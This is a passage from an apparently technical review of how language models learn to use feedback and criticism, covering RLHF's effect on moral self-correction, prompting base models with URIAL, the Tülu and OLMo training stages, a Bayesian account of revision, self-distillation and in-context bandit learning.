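One test used questions that cannot be answered from the text. For example, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right choice is "Can't be determined", and choosing the grandfather counts toward a bias score. Some prompts also included an instruction: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." After 800 steps of RLHF, adding this instruction reduced the largest model's bias score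 by about 43%. When the model also wrote out how to avoid bias before answering, the reduction was about 84%. More RLHF lowered the score even without the instruction, but lowered it more with it, so the model had become more responsive to the instruction.

In another test, Ganguli and colleagues had the model advise a law professor on whether to admit a student, and changed only the student's race. When told to ignore race, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than white ones after 50 steps of RLHF. The difference disappeared at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. More training had strengthened the model's response to the instruction until it overcorrected. A third test examined which pronouns the model chose for people in various occupations. The largest model could follow instructions either to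 avoid gender stereotypes or to match real employment statistics after 50 steps, and extra RLHF had no clear effect.

In these tests of moral self-correction, the instruction comes before the model has answered, so the model isn't correcting an earlier answer. In the notation used earlier, it draws from π(y | x, f), with no attempt y₀ in the prompt. Later papers dispute the finding. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) challenges the conclusion that the ability appears only at 22 billion parameters, while *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are poor at using outside feedback for moral self-correction.

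MINT and Ganguli and colleagues can both be right because they measured different things. A model can follow the instruction about stereotypes by choosing "Can't be determined", which doesn't require new knowledge or fixing an earlier answer. RLHF rewards answers that people like, and people tend to like answers that respect the request and avoid prejudice, so RLHF directly encourages success on this test. MINT requires a working program or a correct number, which has much less to do with whether raters like a chat response. Ganguli and colleagues also used the dialogue format their models had trained on and gave no worked examples, whereas MINT used a format unfamiliar to chat models and included an example to copy.

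The two studies also cover different stretches of training. Ganguli and colleagues compared models with different amounts of RLHF but tested none without it. MINT compares only base models and finished chat models. Responsiveness could rise during one part of training and fall during another. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes such a pattern found by Goyal and colleagues. During instruction tuning, models' reliance on information in the prompt that contradicted memorized facts first rose and then fell. The 2026 paper's own experiments link heavier post-training to a greater loss of steerability, the ability of text in the prompt to move a model away from its default behaviour.

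### What tuning adds beyond format and style

If a base model can already use feedback, tuning might only teach it to behave like an assistant. This is a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a style of response.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama 2 7B and its RLHF version, that choice was also the base model's most probable token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the lower-ranked tokens reflected style or caution, such as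 "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Agreement between the two models increased over the course of the answer.

This method makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from text that the tuned model wrote. One different word near the start could lead to an entirely different response, such as a refusal instead of an answer. Average agreement across tokens is also a poor measure of whether a model follows feedback. In the example "Don't include n", the right and wrong programs differ only in whether the model writes `+ 1`, so a model could agree with another on almost every token and still ignore the feedback.

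Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models by prompting alone. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in total. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its supervised version. The base version of Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74, compared with 4.67 for its RLHF version. The smaller Llama 2 7B base model averaged 4.33, below the 4.47 of its RLHF version but above the 2.90 it averaged with a plain prompt and no examples.

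URIAL leaves the base model's weights unchanged, but human preferences still influence its answers through the examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues modelled these examples on the polite, list-filled answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a style they attribute to those models' preference training.

They also reported, based on a single case study, that URIAL could handle longer conversations. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. The table shows three of the paper's comparisons.

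| Model | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base with URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

The base models did respectably on the first turn, but most fell well behind on the second. The second turn matters more for feedback because the model has to respond to a message that follows its own answer. The drop was especially large for GPT-4, so a capable base model is not necessarily good at handling follow-up messages.

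Some of the difficulty came from the prompt. URIAL's examples all end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and a second answer to each, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-turn examples, set apart by a heading, raised it to 6.71, still a point below the Instruct model. Mistral 7B improved less. GPT-4o, a preference-trained model, had written the second answers in these examples, so the base models were again imitating a preference-trained model.

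Sampling settings also had a surprisingly large effect on scores. With no examples, the Mistral 7B base model scored 6.61 on the first turn when it always took the most probable token and avoided repeating itself. URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The tuned version did about equally well across all the settings Zhao and colleagues tried. One benefit of tuning, then, is that the model still writes good answers when the sampling program sometimes picks less likely tokens.

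The most useful experiment for separating format from skill compared putting the same single-turn examples in a base model's prompt with fine-tuning the model on them. With few examples, the two methods gave similar results on first answers, though prompting was better for Llama 3.1 8B with 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning was clearly better for second answers. Adding examples to the prompt made second answers worse, eventually worse than those of the base model with no examples, while adding examples to the fine-tuning data improved them. So supervised fine-tuning, without preference training, taught the models something that carried over to a second turn, even though the data contained only single turns.

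Supervised models may have learned something fairly simple from fine-tuning. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on responses alone, with the instructions removed, and the models followed instructions afterwards. Models fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing poetry, also answered other requests, including ones for recipes. The pretrained model must already connect instructions with suitable responses, and crude training is enough to make it follow instructions.

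Other work finds limits to the superficial view. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that shallow changes in the final choice of token accounted for much of the effect of tuning, particularly on safety and toxic language, but not all of it. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the skills of reasoning models go deeper than chat style. Using a diagnosis to repair a program is closer to reasoning than to style, so results about polite phrasing may not apply to it.

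### Which models have had no preference training

A model's name does not reliably show how it was trained. Scheurer and colleagues used OpenAI's FeedME model to revise summaries and equated it with InstructGPT, the name Ouyang and colleagues gave to a model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's model index, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), lists text-davinci-002 as a FeedME model. That model was fine-tuned on human demonstrations and on only those model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7.

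That selection puts FeedME between supervised and preference training. If r is the rating of an output y, this part of the training maximizes the sum of 1[r = 7] log π(y | x), where the bracket equals 1 for a top-rated output and 0 otherwise. Unlike DPO, it doesn't train the model on lower-rated outputs, but human judgements of quality still decide which outputs the model imitates, much as a reward would. FeedME's success at revising summaries is therefore not clean evidence about models without preference training, but base GPT-3's word removal and CodeGen-Mono's program repairs are.

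| Model | Training after pretraining | Human preferences involved? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, CodeGen-Mono, Llama 2 base | none | no |
| text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | supervised | yes, through selection of outputs |
| text-davinci-003 | reinforcement learning with a reward model | yes |
| Vicuna 1.5 | supervised, on ChatGPT conversations | indirectly |
| Code Llama Instruct | supervised, partly on proprietary data | possibly |
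| OLMo 2 SFT | supervised, partly on synthetic data | probably, indirectly |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | supervised, DPO, then checkable rewards | yes |

"Instruct" once commonly meant a supervised model, and Wang and colleagues class Code Llama Instruct that way. In recent open families, it usually means the final model from a longer training process. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the released checkpoints of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In each family, the final model comes after a DPO stage, so anyone who wants a model with only supervised fine-tuning has to choose the checkpoint labelled SFT.

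An SFT checkpoint can inherit preferences through its data, even though SFT itself involves no comparison of outputs. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human comparisons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes supervised data that includes synthetic examples. The model's developers removed examples that mentioned a date cutoff, partly because these seemed to make the model begin answers with "As an AI language model". Such phrases come from chat assistants, most of which have had preference training.

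Even without separate tuning, a base model may also have learned from its pretraining text what an assistant does after criticism. Lin and colleagues state that the Llama 2 and Mistral base models had no instruction or preference tuning, but that leaves open what their pretraining text contained. Some developers now put instruction examples or synthetic dialogue into the last part of pretraining, and any recent web crawl will include conversations with chatbots. GPT-3 and CodeGen-Mono predate ChatGPT, so their results are more informative on this point, although the models now look weak.

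### The same model after each stage

Developers of open model families release a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can compare the stages in a way that MINT could not. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) uses the OLMo 2 1B checkpoints because they share an architecture and a tokenizer and differ only in post-training.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) applies this approach to revision. It tests the Llama 3.1 8B base model and the Tülu checkpoints built on it, which add supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The models receive exact feedback on whether their text meets constraints such as a required length. When every checkpoint received the same plain-text prompt, the base model finished with success rates of 0.6%, 22.1% and 0.4% on three sets of tasks. A checkpoint from the end of training reached 12.5%, 28.5% and 45.6%.

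Post-training improved results on these tasks, in one case by a very large amount, while MINT found the opposite for most of its pairs. But these are final success rates, not gains from feedback, so better first attempts may account for part of the improvement. The last checkpoint had also gone through both DPO and reinforcement learning, so comparing the first and last checkpoints doesn't show which stage mattered.

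The prompt format mattered as much as the training. In one comparison, the reinforcement-learning checkpoint led the DPO checkpoint by 3.1 points with the plain-text prompt, but the DPO checkpoint led by 15.8 points when each model received the chat format from its own training. This 19-point change (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 25.2) is more than three times the largest difference in feedback gain within any of MINT's seven matched pairs.

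## How training on text can teach a model to use criticism

Base GPT-3 and CodeGen-Mono both made some use of written corrections, although their developers had trained them only to predict text and code. The models must have learned to do so from their training documents, most likely from pages where someone criticizes a piece of work and a corrected version follows.

Several kinds of document, including forum threads about faulty code, contain an attempt, comments on it and a revision. In code review, a colleague comments on a proposed change and the author submits another. Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, along with short notes in which editors describe their changes. In a tutoring dialogue, the teacher explains what is wrong with an answer and the pupil tries again.

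### What prediction rewards

Suppose a page contains a task x, an attempt y₀, a comment f and a revision y₁, in that order. The log-probability that a model assigns to the page is a sum:

log p(x) + log p(y₀ | x) + log p(f | x, y₀) + log p(y₁ | x, y₀, f).

Pretraining increases the whole sum. The term for the attempt trains the model to write attempts, including their faults. The term for the comment trains it to predict a critic's objections, which takes some ability to judge the attempt. Only the term for the revision rewards using the criticism.

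A model that ignored the comment could only predict the revision from the task and the attempt. Over many such pages, a model that also uses the comment can lower its average loss by as much as

I(y₁; f | x, y₀) = E[log p(y₁ | x, y₀, f) − log p(y₁ | x, y₀)].

This quantity is the conditional mutual information. It is never negative, and it is large when the comment narrows down a revision that would otherwise be hard to guess. Pretraining therefore rewards attention to criticism wherever the criticism helps predict what comes next. The model learns to give the faulty code a high probability only in its position before the complaint.

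Code review shows that comments carry this kind of information. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) points out that the same code can legitimately be changed in many different ways, and models that see the reviewer's comment predict the revised code better than models that don't. Clearer comments help more. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), an instruction-tuned coding model came closer to the developers' real revisions when given cleaned-up comments instead of the originals.

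This argument does not require the revision to be better than the attempt. Prediction teaches a model whatever usually follows criticism, which on many forums is an excuse or a quarrel. In a small example of this, *SaFeRDialogues* (2021) fine-tuned dialogue models on conversations in which one speaker objects to a remark and the other takes the objection well. In one version, only the ordinary training conversations came with character descriptions, so a missing description became a cue to apologize. That model used the word "sorry" in 25% of its replies in general conversation, and only 40% of those replies suited the context.

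### Experiments with feedback in the training text

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) was an early demonstration that predicting comments can teach a model something useful. The model was a memory network, a small network that looks up relevant sentences before it answers. It read short stories, each followed by a question. For example, Mary walks to the kitchen, and the question is "Where is Mary?" A scripted learner answered, correctly or not, and a teacher replied with something like "Yes, that's right!" or "No, the answer is kitchen."

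Weston trained a network to predict a teacher's replies to a scripted learner's answers, without rewards or labelled answers. He then removed the layers that predicted replies and had the network answer questions itself. It got 98% to 100% right, even when the learner had been right only 1% of the time. A network that imitated that learner's answers got 19% right.

This works because predicting whether the teacher will say yes or no requires knowing where Mary is. Weston's design also made that knowledge easy to extract. The network scored every possible answer, marked the one the learner had given, and used the scores and the mark to predict the teacher's reply.

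The table shows how the accuracy of this method, in percent, depended on what the teacher said after a wrong answer.

| Teacher's reply to a wrong answer | Learner right 50% of the time | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, that's incorrect" | 93 | 54 | 30 |
| A hint, such as "No, they are downstairs" | 97 | 99 | 66 |
| A relevant fact from the story | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| The correct answer | 100 | 98 | 99 |
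| The correct answer, but only after the learner asks for help | 23 | 15 | 21 |

A learner that is nearly always wrong learns little from bare verdicts, because the teacher almost always says no. The method also did worse when the learner's mistakes favored one answer. When half of its wrong answers were fixed as "bathroom", accuracy with bare verdicts fell from 93% to 68%. The method failed in the last row because the question no longer came immediately before the useful reply. Questions and useful replies are often separated on real web pages too, although modern networks handle such gaps far better than a memory network did.

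Weston's network improved at answering new questions on the first try, and this improvement was stored in its weights. The network never revised an answer after reading a comment. So the experiment supports the claim that predicting comments teaches a model which answers are right, but it doesn't show whether predicting revisions teaches a model to use comments.

In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, on about five million Wikipedia edits. The model saw a passage and up to three reference documents, and learned to predict the editor's comment and then the edited passage. At test time, a person could supply the comment instead. Given the editor's real comment, PEER produced an exact match for the editor's version 23.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for a version trained and tested without comments.

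The skill carried over to sites whose edits PEER had not seen. On news articles, the overlap between PEER's changes and the human editor's rose from 10.8% without the comment to 21.3% with it. The overlap also rose on all seven question-and-answer forums tested, from a range of 1.6–4.5% to 4.4–11.0%.

PEER also beat base GPT-3, a model nearly 60 times its size. On six editing tasks, each with a short instruction, PEER averaged 42.0 on a metric that rewards adding, deleting and keeping the right words. GPT-3 scored 31.5, and returning the text unchanged scored 28.9, so GPT-3 had apparently learned very little about editing on request from its web text. Schick and colleagues suggest this is because web crawls rarely capture edit histories. A crawler normally collects only the current version of a page. If they are right, edit histories probably contribute little to a base model's ability to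 use criticism. Forum threads and code reviews are more likely sources because they keep the attempt, the comment and often the correction on one page.

An edit comment is also an unusual kind of criticism because it describes a change the editor has just made, such as "fix grammar errors". PEER may therefore have learned to follow instructions more than to respond to feedback. Schick and colleagues also removed edits that other editors later reverted, so human judgements of quality had some influence on the data.

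In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning to predict feedback makes a model better at using it. Their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, handled customer-service requests for a simulated shop by calling tools and reading the output. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model received the output that followed each action, and the main model learned to match the copy's predictions without it. In some runs, the main model also learned to predict the output.

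| Training | Success without the feedback | Success of the copy that sees it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | not reported |
| Matching the copy | 29.4% | 30.1% |
| Matching the copy and predicting feedback | 38.7% | 46.7% |
| Predicting feedback only | 20.1% | not reported |

Success here means succeeding at least once in four tries. The difference between the two columns is the closest thing here to a measure of the gain from feedback. It was 0.7 points without the prediction objective and 8.0 points with it. Guo and colleagues also tried three other strengths for that objective, and the difference was between 8 and 13 points each time. So a model that had learned to predict the feedback made better use of it.

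However, training on prediction alone left the model performing worse than before. Its accuracy at predicting feedback rose only from 32% to 37%, whereas training on both objectives raised it to 73%. The feedback was tool output rather than criticism, and the model had already been through full post-training, so the result is better evidence about a mechanism than about base models.

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict actual critiques. Adding this objective to reinforcement learning improved first answers on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. They warn that rewarding successful revisions does not by itself teach a model to read comments, because the same training could be run with meaningless comments. Klissarov and colleagues also train on a teacher's critiques, but both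 groups combine the critiques with rewards.

### What a decisive test would need

None of these experiments shows where a base model gets the ability. To find out, researchers could pretrain two models from scratch on the same corpus, but swap the comments in one model's copy so that each revision follows a comment on something else. Chen and colleagues swapped the comments in CodeGen-Mono's prompts in the same way. Swapping would break the link between criticism and correction more cleanly than deleting the relevant pages, which would also remove a lot of good code and explanation.

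The comparison would need a third model, trained with an equal amount of unrelated text scrambled, to measure how much scrambling harms a model in general. Researchers would also have to check that the models were equally good at following plain instructions and learning from examples. Otherwise, one model might improve less from feedback because it was weaker overall. The models would also have to be large, because GPT-3 showed a clear ability to remove named words only at 175 billion parameters.

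No published experiment appears to have tested how altering pretraining text affects a model's ability to use criticism. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) comes closest, but it studies learning from examples. The researchers searched pretraining text for pairs of phrases with a similar structure and replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one. They then compared models trained on the damaged text with models trained on clean text. Pretraining from scratch was too expensive, so they continued training existing models. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can unlearn an ability, and testing whether it would have acquired the ability in the first place might give a different result.

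Even a full test could be hard to interpret. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model pretrained only on short programs produced by self-play can learn from examples in its prompt. If general skill at using context can arise that way, a model might handle criticism fairly well without ever having seen a correction follow a complaint. But the kind of data mattered. Models pretrained on two fixed kinds of synthetic data learned to do only some of the six test tasks, or showed little sign of learning from context.

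Adding training text would take fewer resources than removing it. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 17 models copy a nearby example or combine information from across the prompt, and found that about a third tended to copy. In matched training runs, synthetic documents containing a definition followed by a question about it made models more likely to combine information. A similar experiment could add documents in which corrections follow comments, and give the control group documents with shuffled comments.

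### Inferring what the user wanted

The data explain why a model would learn to use criticism, but not how it could choose the right revision for a comment it has never seen. One answer is that predicting text well involves inferring what the text leaves unstated. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a good predictor infers that the list is about nationalities.

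Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this into a theory. They assume that every pretraining document has a hidden concept, which determines how one part of the text leads to the next. A model that predicts such documents perfectly must act as if it were averaging over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

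Each example in the prompt makes some concepts more probable and others less. Unlike real biographies, prompts can jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and each jump makes the model's inference about the concept a little less accurate. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's predictions still become as good as possible as the number of examples grows, provided each example gives more evidence about the concept than the jumps take away.

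Small networks trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts, learned from examples in the prompt. They did better with more examples and with longer ones. When all the training text came from a single concept, extra examples didn't help. Networks trained on random text containing every possible transition between tokens also failed to learn from examples in the prompt. The networks trained on five concepts failed on concepts absent from their training text, which suggests that a model may also be unable to infer from feedback a kind of goal that its training text never contained.

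The theory covers examples and not criticism, but it extends naturally. Let g be the user's goal. Then

p(y₁ | x, y₀, f) = Σ_g p(g | x, y₀, f) p(y₁ | x, g).

The model estimates how probable each goal is given the conversation so far, and weights the text that would suit each goal by that probability. In the running example, the two possible goals are to include n in the list and to leave it out. The numbers below are invented.

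| | n wanted | n not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the comment | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that this user would say "Don't include n" | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Product of the two | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the comment | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Chance of writing `+ 1` with this goal | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.059, gives the fourth row. Before the comment, the chance of writing `+ 1` is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Afterwards it is about 0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.19. The comment changes neither the probabilities in the last row nor the model's weights. The model only had to learn that people who want n in the list seldom say "Don't include n", which doesn't require preferring good code to bad.

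The same reasoning explains why a bare "Wrong." helps less. It fits any goal the first program fails to meet, such as starting from 0, counting down or leaving out n. The model would learn that it had probably guessed the wrong goal, but not which goal was right.

A model might also settle on a single goal instead of averaging. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises this possibility for in-context learning in general. In the example, the model would pick "n not wanted", and the chance of `+ 1` would drop to 0.05. Further comments would then have no effect until one made the model switch goals, and the answer would change all at once.

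### Why criticism can also favour the old answer

The calculation assumed that the attempt gives no information about the goal, which is reasonable if a stranger wrote the code after reading only the request. But if the user wrote it, the code is evidence that the user wants n. Multiplying the two products by 0.95 and 0.05, the chances of writing `+ 1` when n is wanted and when it is not, reduces the probability that n is unwanted from 0.85 to 0.23. The chance of writing `+ 1` again is then 0.75, hardly lower than before the comment.

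Criticism is also evidence about the author's ability. A base model predicts the next piece of text, and if the same person is likely to write it, the prediction depends on how able that person is. People whose code attracts complaints are worse programmers than average, and they sometimes repeat their mistakes. Suppose that, after the complaint, the model gives equal probability to an author who takes the comment into account and one who writes `+ 1` nine times in ten regardless. The chance of `+ 1` is then just over a half, instead of 0.19.

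The wording around the comment should matter a lot. "Here is the version that passed review" suggests a competent author and a successful outcome, while "Here is the student's second try" does not. This may partly explain why a worked example with a successful repair helps base models, and why changing the prompt format changed results so much in the comparison of Tülu checkpoints. Fine-tuning on demonstrations could help for the same reason, because it teaches the model to expect a competent assistant to write what comes next.

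### Real models only approximate Bayes' rule

The hidden-goal account assumes that models update their beliefs as probability theory requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this assumption on simple data. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a biased coin. Its forecast for toss 51 should equal its forecast for toss 60, averaged over all the ways it might fill in the tosses between them. Tosses that the model makes up contain no new information about the coin. In symbols,

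p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k ≥ 1.

Statisticians call this the martingale property, and any Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

Falck and colleagues had Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models continue such sequences. Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed the test over the next 25, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common over the next 100. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test written in words about patients with and without a symptom. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

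These results are only limited evidence against the hidden-goal account. The order of a conversation matters, so the martingale property doesn't apply to it directly. The coin failures appeared mainly in long continuations, where small errors accumulate, whereas a single comment requires only one update. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closest to Bayesian behaviour on coins, and Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse. Still, the invented numbers show how a good predictor would behave, and a real model could do noticeably worse.

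The property also implies that an ideal Bayesian learner would gain nothing, on average, from criticism it generated itself. Any benefit to a real model must come from something else, such as the extra computation it does while writing the critique.

### Measuring the shift token by token

To measure how a comment changes a model's predictions, Hübotter and colleagues compute the probability of each token in the original attempt twice, with and without the feedback in the prompt. The difference at position t is

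Aₜ = log π(y₀,ₜ | x, f, y₀,<ₜ) − log π(y₀,ₜ | x, y₀,<ₜ),

where y₀,ₜ is the token at that position and y₀,<ₜ stands for the tokens before it. A negative value means that the feedback made the token less likely.

With the invented numbers, the value at `+ 1` would be log(0.19 / 0.86), or about −1.5. It would be zero for any token that is equally likely under both goals, such as `return`. Hübotter and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B after the comment "Don't include n". The values were close to zero over most of the program and negative around the mistake, where tokens that would leave n out became more likely. This fits the hidden-goal account, but it would also fit any other account in which the model understands the comment. It is also only one short example, from a heavily post-trained model.

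The same comparison can serve as a training signal. The model writes an attempt and receives feedback, and training then minimizes

L(θ) = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₀,<ₜ) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₀,<ₜ) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The model with feedback in its prompt is the teacher, and the same model without the feedback is the student. Each update moves only the student's predictions toward the teacher's. If the teacher's predictions could also move toward the student's, the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback. This method, called self-distillation, helps only if the model can already use feedback in its prompt.

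Scheurer and colleagues had a model write revisions and then fine-tuned it on the best ones. In self-distillation, the model learns from its old attempt without writing a revision. In one of Song and colleagues' methods, the model writes a revision and is then trained to produce it from the task alone, weighted by how far the revision's score exceeds the average score of the first attempts. Comparing revisions only with each other would give no signal when all of them succeeded, which is when the feedback had worked best.

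Hübotter and colleagues tested self-distillation on 131 recent programming problems, with feedback such as an error message and the input that caused it. Self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, which uses only whether each program passed. Averaging the token values into a single number for each answer still beat GRPO, but by less, so the content of the feedback and the separate values for each token both seem to have helped. Self-distillation's advantage over GRPO was larger for bigger models.

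They then varied the teacher's input. The solutions in this table came from the model's successful attempts at the same problem, if there were any.

| Shown to the teacher | Teacher's accuracy before training | Same test result as the old attempt | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test output | 32.5% | 13.7% | 39.9% |
| A successful solution | 42.4% | 12.1% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 10.1% | 48.3% |
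| Both, plus the old attempt | 39.3% | 30.0% | 44.5% |

Only the test output resembles criticism, and using it alone produced the weakest student. When the teacher also had a solution, adding the test output raised the student's score by 5.7 points, although it barely changed the teacher's own accuracy.

Showing the teacher its old attempt raised the share of new programs that ended with the same test result from 10.1% to 30.0%, and accuracy fell. The student trained this way also gave less varied answers. These results would be expected if the model treats the attempt as evidence that similar answers should follow, even when the prompt describes it as unsuccessful. Copying text from the prompt would have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

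### Comments that follow the attempt

Extra information can also make self-distillation worse. In Hübotter and colleagues' method, the student's success rate fell from 30.4% to 22.5% when Guo and colleagues gave the teacher the correct outcomes and success labels as well as the tool output. This may be partly because a teacher given the right answer would change much more of the attempt than its mistakes.

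Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems in three ways. The first used GRPO with only a correct-or-incorrect reward. The second used self-distillation with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt. The third replaced that solution with a step-by-step critique of the student's attempt, written by a larger model that had read the reference solution. The larger model copied correct steps word for word and rewrote wrong ones, staying as close as possible to the original reasoning.

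| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 19.72% | 26.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% |

Each figure covers 12 answers per problem and comes from the best checkpoint for that measure. The test had only 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose the checkpoints by their scores on those same problems, so the 5-point lead over the reference solution is uncertain.

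The token values are more informative. With the step-by-step critique, they were positive over the correct steps and turned sharply negative after the mistake. With the reference solution, they were negative almost everywhere, even for a fully correct attempt, because the reference used different wording and a different approach, and the teacher gave negative values to every departure from it. A student trained on those values learns to imitate the reference's style as well as to avoid errors.

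Some of the critique's success came from copying. When the critic wrote "This step is correct" without repeating the step, the values over correct steps turned negative again. Having a step's exact words in the prompt made the teacher more likely to predict them, whether or not it had judged the step to be right. The best critiques therefore repeated only the steps before the mistake, which kept the correct steps likely and gave the teacher no wrong step to copy. Hübotter and colleagues' teacher had the whole failed program in its prompt, including the mistake, and repeated the same test result three times as often.

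## Learning from rewards written in the prompt

A bare verdict such as "Wrong." tells a model very little about how to repair one answer. It can be more useful when the prompt contains many past answers, each with its own verdict. In this setting the prompt grows by one triple per round, made up of an input, the model's answer and a reward, and the model must then do better on the next input. If subscripts now count rounds and r is the reward, the answer in round t comes from

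π(yₜ | x₁, y₁, r₁, …, xₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Researchers often call it in-context reinforcement learning when a model's answers improve as the prompt grows, although the weights stay fixed. Others dispute the name because a model could improve in much the same way by imitating its earlier answers.

The main experiments all used instruction-tuned models, most of which had also had preference training. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the role of the reward than about base models.

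### Learning labels by trial and error

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) used five classification tasks with 6 to 150 labels. In Banking77, for example, the model has to name the intent behind a bank customer's question, such as "declined transfer". The prompt never listed the 77 possible labels. A program compared each answer with the correct label and added a verdict in words, such as "The answer 'verify top up' is wrong! You can do better!"

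This is a contextual bandit, a problem in which each round presents a new situation and the learner sees the reward only for the action it chose. The model isn't told which label would have been right, so it has to explore by trying labels that may be worse than its current best guess. If it always gives its best guess, it may never discover that another label is correct.

Monea and colleagues compared three ways of building the prompt:

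1. The naive procedure includes every past round, right or wrong, and drops the oldest when the prompt is full.
2. The positive-only procedure deletes every round in which the model was wrong. It also raises the sampling temperature to 2, so that the sampling program picks unlikely tokens more often and the model tries more labels.
3. The stochastic procedure also keeps only successes, but for each new input it includes each past success with a probability of 10%. The prompt is different every time, so the answers vary even at an ordinary temperature.

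Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, or 5,000 for the two TREC tasks, and accuracy was measured on 500 separate test questions. The table shows Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy in percent. The last column shows ordinary in-context learning, with as many correctly labelled examples as the prompt can hold.

| Task (number of labels) | No examples | Naive | Positive-only | Stochastic | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
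| Banking77 (77) | 6.2 | 17.4 | 57.2 | 72.2 | 86.2 |
| CLINC150 (150) | 15.4 | 10.8 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 96.0 |
| NLU (68) | 20.8 | 23.0 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 87.4 |
| TREC-fine (50) | 14.4 | 1.4 | 53.6 | 70.4 | 81.2 |
| TREC (6) | 44.0 | 29.2 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 88.0 |

The stochastic procedure came within 7 to 14 points of the accuracy reached by learning from correct examples, although the model had to find correct answers by guessing. On three of the five tasks, the model did worse with the naive procedure than with no examples. Larger models learned more. With the stochastic procedure, accuracy on Banking77 reached 36.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 79.4% for the largest (72 billion).

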